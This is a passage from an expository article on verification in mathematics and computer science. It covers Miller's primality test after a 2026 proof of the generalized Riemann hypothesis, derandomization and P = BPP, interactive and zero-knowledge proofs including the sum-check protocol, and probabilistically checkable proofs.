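Mathematicians use the names of these hypotheses loosely, so it matters which version has been proved. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed. The generalized hypothesis is the same statement about the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions, which encode how the primes are distributed among the remainders modulo a given number. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of both, found with Anthropic's Claude and released in computer-checkable form (Rubinstein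 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The "extended" hypothesis often includes L-functions belonging to other number systems, which this proof does not cover.

*Miller's primality test* (1979) assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis only for certain Dirichlet L-functions, those built from Jacobi symbols whose modulus is a prime or a product of two primes. In *Conditional Bounds for the Least Quadratic Non-Residue and Related Problems*, Lamzouri, Li and Soundararajan (2013) use only the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, and obtain a limit half as large as Bach's for numbers without small prime factors.

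Their argument makes it clear where the square of the logarithm comes from. Recall Schoof's exponent E: for every liar b, b^E is either 1 modulo all the prime factors of n or −1 modulo all of them. If two bases have this property, so does their product. But when n has at least two different prime factors, at least half of the bases that share no factor with n lack it. The smallest base without the property must be prime, since otherwise it would be a product of smaller bases that have it. (Powers of a single prime need a slightly different property.)

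Suppose that every prime up to X has the property. One of the functions used to build Dirichlet L-functions, χ, equals 1 at every base with the property but not at all bases. Lamzouri and colleagues give suitable weights to the primes and their powers up to X, multiply each weight by the value of χ there, and add the results. Because χ is 1 at all these numbers, nothing cancels and the total is about X. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, the same total is at most about √X × ln n. So X can be at most about ln² n, and some prime below that limit must be a witness.

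The proof of November 2026 therefore makes Miller's test unconditional. The verdict "prime" is now a theorem about the number, and the same goes for any correct run of the full test from before the proof. Only prime bases are necessary, as in the version in Bernstein's table of primality tests. The verifier can save more by first dividing n by every prime up to ln² n and then using just those primes as bases. For a 1,024-bit prime, the costs compare as follows, supposing that one round takes a millisecond:

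| Bases | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 | 0.04 seconds |
| Every number up to 2 ln² n | about 1,008,000 | 17 minutes |
| Every prime up to 2 ln² n | about 79,000 | 79 seconds |
| Every prime up to ln² n, after trial division | about 42,000 | 42 seconds |

A composite usually fails at the first base, so only primes have to be tested with every base. With fast multiplication, testing one base takes time roughly (log n)^2, according to Bernstein's table. The number of bases also grows as (log n)^2, so Miller's test takes time roughly (log n)^4, compared with (log n)^6 for Lenstra and Pomerance's version of AKS.

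Miller's test also resists the attack that defeats short lists of fixed bases. Every 397-digit composite, including the one Arnault constructed, must have a witness below about 1.7 million. Running the test could be worth a minute of computing for a number that a standard will recommend to everyone, but not for ordinary key generation, where a few random rounds already make the error negligible. In *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (Key Material, 2026), Sophie Schmieg writes that the proof means "nothing at all" for cryptography.

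### Can every randomized algorithm do without coins?

Primality was long the best-known problem with a fast randomized algorithm and no proven fast deterministic one. The conjecture P = BPP is that deterministic algorithms can decide in polynomial time every problem that randomized algorithms can. The obvious way to remove the randomness is to run the algorithm on every possible sequence of coin tosses and take a majority vote, but an algorithm that uses 1,000 tosses would need 2^1000 runs.

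A good pseudorandom generator would make this feasible. Suppose it expands a 30-bit seed into 1,000 bits, and the algorithm accepts with nearly the same probability with these bits as with real coin tosses. Then the majority vote needs only about a billion runs, one for each seed. In general, the seed must be at most a constant multiple of log n bits long, so that the number of seeds stays polynomial.

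Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that such a generator exists if some function is hard enough. Their assumption is that an algorithm can compute the function on n-bit inputs in time 2^(cn), for some constant c, but that any circuit for it (a network of logic gates built for one input length) needs at least 2^(εn) gates, for some ε above zero. The construction builds on earlier work by Noam Nisan and Wigderson:

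1. Choose many subsets of the positions in the seed, such that any two subsets share few positions.
2. For each subset, apply the hard function to the seed bits at those positions, and output the result as one bit.

The inputs to the function are so short that computing it takes only polynomial time. If an efficient algorithm could tell the generator's output from real coin tosses, it could also be used to guess some output bit from the bits before it. Once all the seed bits outside that output bit's subset are fixed, each earlier bit depends on only a few free positions, so a small table can supply it. Combining the guessing method with these tables gives a small circuit that computes the hard function correctly more often than chance. To rule this out, Impagliazzo and Wigderson first converted a function that is hard to compute correctly on every input into one that is hard even to guess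 better than chance.

A hitting set is weaker than a generator but would also be enough to remove the randomness. It is a list of coin sequences chosen so that every small circuit that accepts a large share of all sequences accepts at least one on the list. *Hitting Sets Give Two-Sided Derandomization of Small Space* (2022) gives a short proof that a hitting set constructible in polynomial time would imply P = BPP. Miller's list of bases works like a hitting set for a single problem, since it contains a witness for every composite of a given length.

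Some limits on the power of randomness can be proved without unproven assumptions. *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) goes through a proof by Clemens Lautemann, which starts by repeating a BPP algorithm until its error is at most 2^−n. If the right answer is "yes", almost every coin sequence leads to acceptance, and there is a short list of shifts such that every sequence leads to acceptance after at least one of them. If the right answer is "no", so few sequences lead to acceptance that no list of this length works for every sequence. A BPP problem thus reduces to a question of the form "is there a list such that for every sequence ...?" P = NP would also imply P = BPP, because an efficient algorithm could then answer all such questions.

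### Polynomial identities and the results of 2026

Polynomial identity testing is perhaps the most important remaining candidate for a problem that needs randomness. The task is to decide whether two algebraic expressions are equal for all values of their variables. Multiplying out the brackets gives the answer, but the result can be exponentially long. A randomized test instead substitutes random numbers for the variables and compares the two values. If the expressions differ and have degree at most d, they agree with probability at most d/N when each variable takes a random value from a set of N numbers. Freivalds' test is a special case in which the variables are the entries of r.

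In 2004 Valentine Kabanets and Impagliazzo tied this problem to the permanent, a sum of products of matrix entries that resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. They showed that if no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, then a deterministic algorithm can test identities between formulas in subexponential time, meaning less than 2^(n^ε) for every ε above zero. They also showed that if a deterministic test runs in polynomial time, then either the permanent has no such circuits or some problem in a much larger class than NP has no polynomial-size logic circuits. Proving P = BPP therefore meant proving that something was hard to compute, which mathematicians had found very difficult.

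On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the missing statement about the permanent, known as VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the minimum circuit sizes as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) for Anthropic's proof and exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)) for OpenAI's. Both grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Combined with the theorem of Kabanets and Impagliazzo, these bounds give a subexponential-time test for formula identities without any assumption, but not a polynomial-time one. The proofs also establish one of the lower bounds that a polynomial-time test would imply, so that implication is no longer an obstacle to finding such a test.

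Aaronson also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that satisfying certain simple logical formulas takes exponential time. This rules out one candidate for Impagliazzo and Wigderson's hard function. Their assumption could still be true, because the function they need may be far harder than anything in NP.

Randomness has turned out to be unnecessary in several narrower settings. L is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory proportional to log n, enough to hold a few positions in the input. RL and BPL also allow the algorithm to toss coins, with one-sided error in RL and two-sided error in BPL. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that L = RL = BPL, which Fortnow (2026) calls a "full derandomization" of this kind of computation in *Open No More*. The proof does not carry over to P = BPP, because an algorithm with so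 little memory cannot store most of its coin tosses, whereas a polynomial-time algorithm can store them all and search them for patterns.

Bipartite matching is the problem of deciding whether two groups of n people can be paired off so that everyone gets an acceptable partner. Since the 1980s computer scientists had known how to solve it very quickly on many processors at once, but only by using randomness. Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani gave each possible pair a random weight, which makes it likely that only one complete matching has the lowest total weight, so that all the processors look for the same one. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson 2026) reports that Chatterjee, Ghosh and three colleagues removed the randomness from this algorithm in June 2026. NC is the class of problems that parallel computers can solve this quickly without randomness. Bipartite matching is also a case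 of identity testing, because a complete matching exists exactly when the determinant of a certain matrix of variables is not identically zero.

P = BPP is still a conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the October results in theoretical computer science and related fields, includes the theorem about L and a deterministic method for factoring polynomials, but it contains no proof of P = BPP. Even a proof might change little in practice, because the conjecture allows any polynomial slowdown. Randomness could still save time on problems in P, as it does in Freivalds' test.

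### Why an interactive proof needs its coins

All these results concern a verifier that works alone. If P = BPP, such a verifier would need methods between deduction and induction only to save work, as is already the case for primality. Someone who has accepted a number as prime after forty random rounds could have proved it deductively with about a thousand times as much work.

An interactive proof is different because the prover can adapt to the questions. In Goldreich's fable, if Zeus had poured the hundred glasses in an order that Athena knew, she could have named every source without tasting. More generally, if the verifier makes no random choices, its first question depends only on the claim, and each later question only on the claim and the answers so far. The prover can therefore work out the whole conversation in advance and write it down. The verifier accepts or rejects a given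 conversation with certainty, so if the soundness error is below 1, no answers can get a false claim accepted. The written conversation is then a certificate of the kind that defines NP.

When the number of exchanges is fixed, researchers expect coins to add nothing beyond NP. Under a stronger hardness assumption than Impagliazzo and Wigderson's, a generator could reduce the possible questions to a short list, and the prover could write down its answers to all of them. But if the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the claim, interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE. Removing the coins from every such proof would mean that NP = PSPACE. Hardly anyone believes this, and P = BPP is not known to imply it.

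## Questioning a prover who knows more than you

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power asks a prover random questions, then accepts or rejects a claim. Two versions appeared independently in 1985. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) presents the one in which the verifier tosses its coins in secret, while in László Babai's version the prover sees every toss. The verifier only needs to "trust the randomness of its own coin tosses" (Goldwasser et al., 1989), so the prover may be dishonest and have unlimited computing power.

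### Telling two graphs apart

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six vertices and six edges, with two edges at each vertex, but they are not isomorphic because the hexagon is in one piece. In large graphs the difference can be much harder to find.

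A relabelling certifies that two graphs are isomorphic. There is no such obvious certificate that they are not, and Goldreich noted in 1994 that nobody knew whether a short one always exists. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, showed that a conversation can take its place:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, relabels its vertices at random and sends the result to the prover.
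2. The prover names the graph that it came from.
3. If the answer is wrong, the verifier rejects. Otherwise it starts again with fresh coins, and accepts after k correct answers.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell which one the verifier relabelled. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A false claim therefore survives k rounds with probability 2^−k, as in Goldreich's fable of the nectar jars. More computing power would not help a cheating prover, because the copy contains no information about the verifier's coin flip. Soundness against a prover with unlimited computing power is called statistical soundness.

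Goldwasser and colleagues had used the same idea with numbers. Modulo 7, the squares of the numbers from 1 to 6 are 1, 2 and 4, and multiplying these by 3 gives 3, 6 and 5. A prover who claims that 3 is not a square modulo 7 has to tell random squares from random squares multiplied by 3. If 3 were a square, the products would be squares too, and the prover would have to guess. Their verifier sends n such numbers at once, so one exchange reduces the error to 2^−n.

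### Secret coins and public coins

If the prover could see which graph the verifier had picked, it would always give the right answer, even for isomorphic graphs. Yet Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that public coins can replace secret ones in any interactive proof. For graphs, the replacement relies on counting. Suppose that each graph has n vertices and no symmetries, so that it has n! different relabelled copies, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. The two graphs together then have 2 × n! copies if they are not isomorphic, but only n! if they are. The prover has to show that the larger count is correct:

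1. The verifier publicly draws a random hash function, which assigns one of 4 × n! values to every graph, and a random target value.
2. The prover looks for a copy of either graph with the target value and sends it together with the relabelling that produced it.

With a suitable kind of hash function, the prover can succeed with probability at least 3/8 if the graphs are not isomorphic, and at most 1/4 if they are. After several hundred rounds, the verifier can tell these rates apart. (Graphs with symmetries need a small correction to the count.)

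The public version is harder for the honest prover, who has to search a huge set for a copy with the right value. Goldreich (2018) notes in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* that the known conversion to public coins does not keep the prover efficient, and that this seems inherent.

### The sum-check protocol

The most useful interactive proof checks a claimed sum. It grew out of a technique in Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*. Let g be a polynomial in v variables. The prover claims that H is the sum of g over all inputs in which every variable is 0 or 1. The verifier can compute g at a single point, but it can't add up the values at all 2^v inputs because there are too many. All arithmetic is in a finite field, such as the remainders modulo a prime.

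1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X). It claims that this is what remains of the sum when x₁ is left as an unknown X and each of the other variables takes the values 0 and 1.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H and that the degree of g₁ is no higher than the degree of x₁ in g. It rejects if either check fails.
3. The verifier draws a random element r₁ of the field and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that g sums to g₁(r₁) when x₁ = r₁, which leaves one variable fewer.
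4. They treat the remaining variables in the same way. In the second round, for example, the verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(r₁).
5. After the last round, the verifier computes g(r₁, …, r_v) itself and accepts only if it equals g_v(r_v).

The polynomial g = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ sums to 12 over the eight inputs. An honest prover finds the first message by replacing x₁ with X and adding up the four cases for x₂ and x₃. The term 2X³ appears four times, X appears twice and 1 appears once, which gives 8X³ + 2X + 1. The table shows an honest prover, who claims 12, and a dishonest one, who claims 13. The arithmetic is modulo 101, and the verifier draws 2, 3 and 6.

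| Round | Honest prover | Dishonest prover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1; check 1 + 11 = 12; value at 2 is 69 | 8X³ + 3X + 1; check 1 + 12 = 13; value at 2 is 71 |
| 2 | X + 34; check 34 + 35 = 69; value at 3 is 37 | 3X + 34; check 34 + 37 = 71; value at 3 is 43 |
| 3 | 5X + 16; check 16 + 21 = 37; value at 6 is 46 | 11X + 16; check 16 + 27 = 43; value at 6 is 82 |
| End | g(2, 3, 6) = 46, accept | g(2, 3, 6) = 46, reject |

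The dishonest prover can't send the true first polynomial, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, not the claimed 13. The false polynomial it sends instead passes the check but differs from the true one by X, so it is wrong everywhere except at 0. Once the verifier draws 2, the prover has to defend a total of 71 when the true total is 69, so it has to lie again. Each lie passes its own check, but the last is about a value the verifier can compute. The claimed and true values differ by 82 − 46 = 36, the product of the three random numbers. This prover would have escaped only if one of those numbers had been 0, which happens about 3% of the time.

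A cleverer prover can do slightly better. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d roots. In the first round the degree is 3, so a false message can agree with the true one at up to three points. If the verifier draws one of these, the new claim is true and the prover can answer honestly from then on. In the second and third rounds the messages are straight lines, which agree at one point at most. In a field with |F| elements, the soundness error is therefore at most

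3/|F| + 1/|F| + 1/|F| = 5/|F|.

That is just under 5% for a field of 101 elements and about 1.5 × 10^−38 for one of 2^128 elements. For a polynomial in v variables with degree at most d in each, the same argument gives vd/|F|.

The verifier must check the degree. Otherwise, the prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that equals the true one everywhere except at 1, where its value is 12 instead of 11. The values at 0 and 1 would then add up to 13, and the verifier would have only a 1/101 chance of drawing 1 and catching the error.

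The order of the messages matters just as much. A prover who knew in advance that the verifier would draw r₁ = 2 could start with 8X³ + 69X + 69. Modulo 101, its values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, and its value at 2 is 69, both of which are what the verifier expects. The prover could then answer honestly and be sure of success. The verifier in this protocol sends every random number to the prover, but it must not draw a number until it has received the message it will use that number to test.

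### Proving that a formula has no solution

Many claims that don't look like sums can become sums. Take a logical formula whose variables are true (1) or false (0). A satisfying assignment, one that makes the formula true, certifies that the formula is satisfiable. Nobody knows of a short certificate that works for every unsatisfiable formula. Arithmetization turns the formula into a polynomial by three rules:

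- NOT a becomes 1 − a.
- a AND b becomes ab.
- a OR b becomes a + b − ab.

When the variables are 0 or 1, the polynomial is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. Its sum over all assignments is the number of satisfying assignments, so a prover can show that there are none by running the sum-check protocol with H = 0.

For example, "(a OR b) AND NOT a AND NOT b" becomes (a + b − ab)(1 − a)(1 − b). This polynomial is 0 for all four assignments but not everywhere. The honest first message is X − X², which is 0 at both 0 and 1. If the verifier draws 2, the prover must defend the value −2. The second message is −(2 − X)(1 − X), whose values at 0 and 1 are −2 and 0, which add up to −2. If the verifier then draws 3, the value is again −2, which matches the original polynomial at a = 2 and b = 3.

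For a formula with n variables, the field needs more than 2^n elements. Modulo 101, for example, a formula with exactly 101 satisfying assignments would appear to have none. If the variables occur S times in total in the formula, the degrees add up to at most S, and the soundness error is at most S/|F|. With 100 variables and 1,000 occurrences, this error is below 10^−27. The verifier needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial, although there are about 10^30 assignments.

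This surprised theorists, who Lund and colleagues write had generally believed interactive proofs could do little more than NP, and in particular could not prove claims of this kind. Their own protocol verified permanents, the sums of products of matrix entries that also feature in the result VP ≠ VNP. One can expand the permanent of a matrix into permanents of smaller matrices, and expand those in turn, but checking them all would take far too long, so the verifier merges claims.

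Suppose the prover has claimed that matrices C and D have permanents c and d. The permanent of C + x(D − C) is a polynomial in x that equals the permanent of C at x = 0 and the permanent of D at x = 1. The prover sends what it claims is this polynomial, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 are c and d. The verifier then picks a random a and goes on to test only the claim that the permanent of C + a(D − C) equals the polynomial's value at a. If either original claim was false, this one is almost certainly false too.

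The prover in this protocol answers only questions about permanents. Someone with an untrusted program for computing permanents can therefore use it as the prover and check its answers without any other help.

### Everything in PSPACE

Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Any such problem can be written as a formula with alternating quantifiers, such as "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that ...". The claim that a player can force a win in a board game has this form, because it means that there is a move such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on until the opponent loses.

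These quantifiers can also be written as arithmetic on a polynomial P. "For every x" becomes P(0) × P(1), and "there is an x" becomes P(0) + P(1) − P(0) × P(1). The prover and verifier can then remove the quantifiers one at a time, much as they remove variables in the sum-check protocol. But each quantifier can double the degree in the remaining variables. After 100 quantifiers the degree could be 2^100, so the prover's polynomials would be too long to send and the soundness bound would be useless.

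Shamir kept the degree low by adding dummy variables, and Alexander Shen later found a simpler way. Only the values at 0 and 1 affect whether the formula is true, so Shen replaced P(x) with the straight line (1 − x)P(0) + xP(1), which has the same values there. The prover and verifier do this for every remaining variable after each quantifier. Each replacement takes one more round, in which the prover sends P and the verifier tests it at a fresh random point. For n variables this adds roughly n² rounds, and the degree stays low throughout.

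Conversely, every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE. A computer can go through every possible conversation in turn, reusing the same memory, and work out how often the best prover would succeed. This may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory. The theorem is IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. The verifier needs the formula itself for its final evaluation, and the theorem can fail for computations that consult a black box, such as human judgment.

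The result means that a polynomial-time verifier, with fair coins and an untrusted prover to question, can check any claim that a computer could settle with polynomial memory, even if that computer would run for longer than the age of the universe. Almost everyone believes, but no one has proved, that PSPACE contains problems with no efficient algorithm, so that the verifier could not settle all of these claims alone. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP do not settle this, because they rule out small circuits of additions and multiplications for the permanent, but not algorithms that work on the digits of the numbers.

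Paradise (2026) says in the course slides *Self-Proving Models* that "any problem you could dream of solving" can be verified efficiently with an untrusted prover's help. That is a fair description of the verifier's side, but the prover's work can be infeasible. For a formula with 100 variables, the prover in the sum-check protocol has to add up about 2^100 values if it knows no shortcut. At 10^18 additions per second, this would take about 40,000 years.

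### When the honest prover is limited too

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum proposed doubly-efficient interactive proofs. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier runs in close to linear time, little more than it needs to read the input. The proofs remain sound against cheating provers with unlimited computing power. The verifier could solve the problem alone, just as it could multiply the matrices in Freivalds' test, but questioning a prover takes much less work.

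Counting the triangles in a graph shows how this can work. Suppose the graph has 1,024 vertices, and let A(x, y) be 1 if an edge joins x and y, and 0 otherwise. Adding up A(x, y) × A(y, z) × A(x, z) over all triples of vertices gives six times the number of triangles, because each triangle appears in six orders. To apply the sum-check protocol, one writes each vertex as ten binary digits and extends A to a polynomial in those digits. For example, the polynomial for a graph with two vertices and one edge is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

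The full sum has 30 variables, each of degree at most 2, so the protocol takes 30 rounds and the prover sends about 90 numbers. The verifier's main task is to evaluate the extended A at three points, which takes a few million steps, while the sum has about a billion terms. The soundness error is at most 60/|F|. A field with more than six billion elements is large enough to hold the answer and keeps the error below one in 100 million.

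Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol applies this idea to whole computations. It represents a computation as a layered circuit, where every gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The verifier starts with the prover's claim about the output. The sum-check protocol turns a claim about one layer into claims about two values in the layer below, and the verifier merges these into one, much as Lund and colleagues merged claims about permanents. The last claim is about the input, and the verifier can check it without the prover's help.

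The verifier's time depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of layers, and hardly at all on the number of gates, so the protocol works best for computations that can run in parallel. Adding a million numbers in pairs, for example, takes almost a million gates but only 20 layers. The wiring must also follow a simple rule, or the verifier would have to read a description of the whole circuit.

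Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found a different method in 2016 for long computations that use little memory. The prover sends the contents of the memory at a series of checkpoints, which splits the computation into shorter stretches. Checking one random stretch out of a hundred would usually miss a single faulty one, and checking each of them separately would save no work. They instead use a batch proof, which verifies all the stretches together with much less work than verifying each one separately. They then apply the same method to the shorter stretches.

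Goldreich explains that doubly-efficient proofs can exist only for problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time and that some algorithm, perhaps a different and much slower one, can solve with nearly linear memory. For problems that take longer to solve, one can let the honest prover's time grow with the length of the computation. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (2026) describes the aim as a prover that needs only polynomially more time than the computation. For problems in PSPACE, this is so far possible with a polynomial-time verifier if the computation takes at most n^O(√(log n / log log n)) steps, slightly more than polynomial. The improvement came from better batch proofs, the subject of *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025).

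### Convincing someone without teaching them anything

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also wanted to know how much a verifier learns from a proof beyond the truth of the claim. A relabelling that proves two graphs isomorphic gives away the relabelling itself, which the prover might want to keep secret. In a zero-knowledge proof the verifier learns only that the claim is true. Goldreich gives this example for isomorphic graphs:

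1. The prover sends a random relabelled copy of the first graph.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks how to get this copy from either the first or the second graph.
3. The prover gives the relabelling, and the verifier checks it.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the copy can match only one of them, so the prover fails with probability at least 1/2. If they are isomorphic, a prover who knows the secret relabelling can answer either question. The prover must use a fresh copy every time, because answers to both questions about the same copy would reveal how to turn one graph into the other.

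The proof that the verifier learns nothing else uses a simulator, an efficient program that produces the same kind of conversation without knowing the secret. The simulator guesses which of the two graphs the verifier will ask about, makes a relabelled copy of that graph and runs the verifier's program to get the actual question. If the guess was right, the simulator can answer, because it made the copy itself. If not, it starts again. Since the graphs are isomorphic, the copy doesn't reveal the guess, so the guess is right half the time and a round takes two attempts on average. The simulated conversations occur with exactly the same probabilities as real ones. Running the simulator would therefore let the verifier work out anything it could work out from talking to the prover.

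The simulator has to work for every efficient verifier, including one that breaks the rules. The protocol for non-isomorphic graphs fails this requirement because a dishonest verifier could send a third graph that it had found elsewhere and learn which of the two original graphs it matches. To prevent this, the prover can refuse to answer until it receives evidence that the verifier made the graph in the prescribed way.

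Goldreich and colleagues showed that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. This assumption is unproved, since it would imply that P and NP are different. Their example is a map that the prover can colour with three colours so that no two neighbours match:

1. The prover randomly swaps the three colours around and locks the colour of each country in a separate box.
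2. The verifier chooses two neighbouring countries at random.
3. The prover opens those two boxes, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.

An encrypted message can serve as the box if the prover cannot change the contents later. The verifier sees only two different colours in random order, so a simulator can put any two different colours in the boxes it expects the verifier to open. If no valid colouring exists, at least one pair of neighbours must fail the check. On a map with 1,000 pairs of neighbours, a cheating prover may then pass a round with probability 0.999, and it takes about 13,800 rounds to bring its chance of passing them all below one in a million.

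Any problem in NP can be converted into a colouring problem, so this also covers mathematical theorems that have formal proofs of reasonable length. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes the result as "highly convincing (but not absolutely certain) evidence" that the theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof. Under the same assumption about one-way functions, every interactive proof has a zero-knowledge version, so the method extends to all of PSPACE.

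The sum-check protocol isn't zero-knowledge by itself (ZKProof, 2020). When the prover uses it to count satisfying assignments, the first message already reveals how many of them set the first variable to true. Cryptographic versions hide these values in the digital equivalent of locked boxes.

Simulation also explains why a record of the conversation need not convince anyone else. To fake a proof that the hexagon and the pair of triangles are isomorphic, someone can toss the verifier's coin first, then make a relabelled copy of whichever graph it selects. Twenty rounds take twenty easy steps, and every answer in the record is correct. A prover making the same false claim to a real verifier would get through twenty rounds with a probability of less than one in a million. The verifier is convinced because it received each copy before tossing the coin. An outsider who reads the record would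 need some other assurance that this was the order, and that the coin was fair.

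## Checking a long proof by reading a few places

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If one line is wrong and a reader checks 1,000 lines at random, the chance of finding the error is about 0.006%. To have a 50% chance, the reader would have to check half the proof.

One wrong line is enough to ruin a proof. If a step wrongly concludes that 0 = 1, anything follows from it, even if every other line is valid. So the people who checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had computers read all of it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that several independent programs accepted the exported proof. The export is 61.6 gigabytes, according to *Verification files for the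 Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The fastest program read it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

In the early 1990s computer scientists found a way to rewrite formal proofs so that spot checks are enough to test them. The rewritten proof is longer, but any text offered as a proof of a false claim fails a fixed fraction of the possible checks. The verifier therefore needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the original proof was.

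### Proofs made for spot checks

A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a string of bits that a verifier checks by reading a few randomly chosen positions. Two numbers describe the verifier: how many coins it tosses, r, and how many bits it reads, q. Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*, set out its work as follows:

1. The verifier tosses r coins and uses the results, together with the claim, to compute q positions.
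2. It reads the bits at those positions.
3. It accepts or rejects on the basis of these bits.

If the claim is true, there must be a string that the verifier accepts however its coin tosses turn out. If the claim is false, the verifier must reject every string, even one that looks nothing like an encoded proof, with at least some fixed probability, which Goldreich sets at 1/2.

The number of coins limits the useful length of the proof. The coin tosses have 2^r possible results, so the verifier could look at no more than q × 2^r positions across all of them, and the prover can leave out the rest. To keep the proof's length polynomial in the length n of the claim, r should be at most a constant multiple of log n.

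A proof would add nothing for a verifier that tosses no coins and reads only about log n bits of it, because the verifier could try all the possible values of those bits itself.

A PCP is fixed before the verifier tosses its coins, unlike the answers in an interactive proof. As in the earlier protocols, the prover must not be able to predict the tosses.

### The Hadamard encoding

The simplest PCP relies on an encoding that turns a change of one bit into a change of half the text. The Hadamard encoding of an n-bit string u has one entry for each of the 2^n strings x of the same length. The entry is

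u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + uₙxₙ (mod 2),

which is 1 if u and x share an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The strings 101 and 100 differ only in their last bit, but their encodings differ in four places out of eight:

| x | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoding of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

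The encodings of any two different strings differ in exactly half the places, for the same reason that Freivalds' test catches an error at least half the time.

A dishonest prover may supply an invalid encoding, so the verifier has to test it. A table A is valid exactly when A(x) + A(y) = A(x + y) for all x and y, with all addition modulo 2. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proposed drawing x and y at random, reading the three entries and checking whether the equation holds. Valid tables always pass. A table that differs from the nearest valid one in a fraction δ of its entries fails with probability at least δ. For example, the encoding of 101 with one wrong entry, at 001, has δ = 1/8 and fails for 18 of the 64 possible pairs.

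A later analysis by Mihir Bellare and four colleagues explains this bound. Give each valid table a score, the fraction of entries where it agrees with A minus the fraction where it disagrees. The squares of all the scores add up to 1, and the probability that A passes turns out to be

1/2 + 1/2 × (the sum of the cubes of the scores).

The highest score is 1 − 2δ. The sum of the cubes is at most the highest score times the sum of the squares. The squares sum to 1, so this bound is also 1 − 2δ, and A passes with probability at most 1 − δ.

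A table with one wrong entry in a billion will nearly always pass, and the prover may have put the error in the entry that the verifier needs next. The verifier can guard against this by self-correction. To find the value at x, it draws a random string s and adds A(s) and A(s + x), which sum to A(x) in a valid table. Suppose the table differs from the nearest valid table in at most a fraction δ of its entries. Each of the two positions is uniformly random on its own, so each entry is wrong with probability at most δ. The verifier therefore gets the nearest valid table's value at x with probability at least 1 − 2δ, wherever the errors are.

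### Checking a system of equations

Checking a formal proof is a computation on bits, and arithmetization can turn each elementary step into an equation modulo 2, such as c = ab for AND or c = 1 + a for NOT. The claim that a theorem has a formal proof of at most a given length then becomes the claim that a system of quadratic equations has a solution. The unknowns are the bits of the proof and the intermediate bits computed while checking it. The verifier can write down the equations but does not know a solution.

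Suppose that the prover has a solution u with n bits. It supplies two tables: A, the Hadamard encoding of u, and B, the Hadamard encoding of the n² products of two bits of u. The verifier then does the following:

1. It runs the linearity test once on A and once on B.
2. It draws random strings x and y, multiplies A(x) by A(y), and compares the result with the entry of B that belongs to the list of products of a bit of x and a bit of y. It reads that entry of B by self-correction.
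3. It adds up a random selection of the equations. The result is a single equation, and the terms with unknowns in it add up to one entry of B. (A single bit such as u₁ counts as the product u₁u₁.) The verifier reads this entry by self-correction and checks the equation.

Step 2 tests whether B encodes the products of the bits of u. If it doesn't, the two sides differ with probability at least 1/4, because the argument for Freivalds' test applies once to x and once to y. Step 3 tests whether u solves the equations. If u violates even one of them, it also violates the sum of a random selection of them with probability 1/2. For example, the equations u₁u₂ = 1 and u₁ + u₂ = 1 have no common solution, and u = 11 satisfies only the first. Of the four possible selections, the two that include the second equation expose the error.

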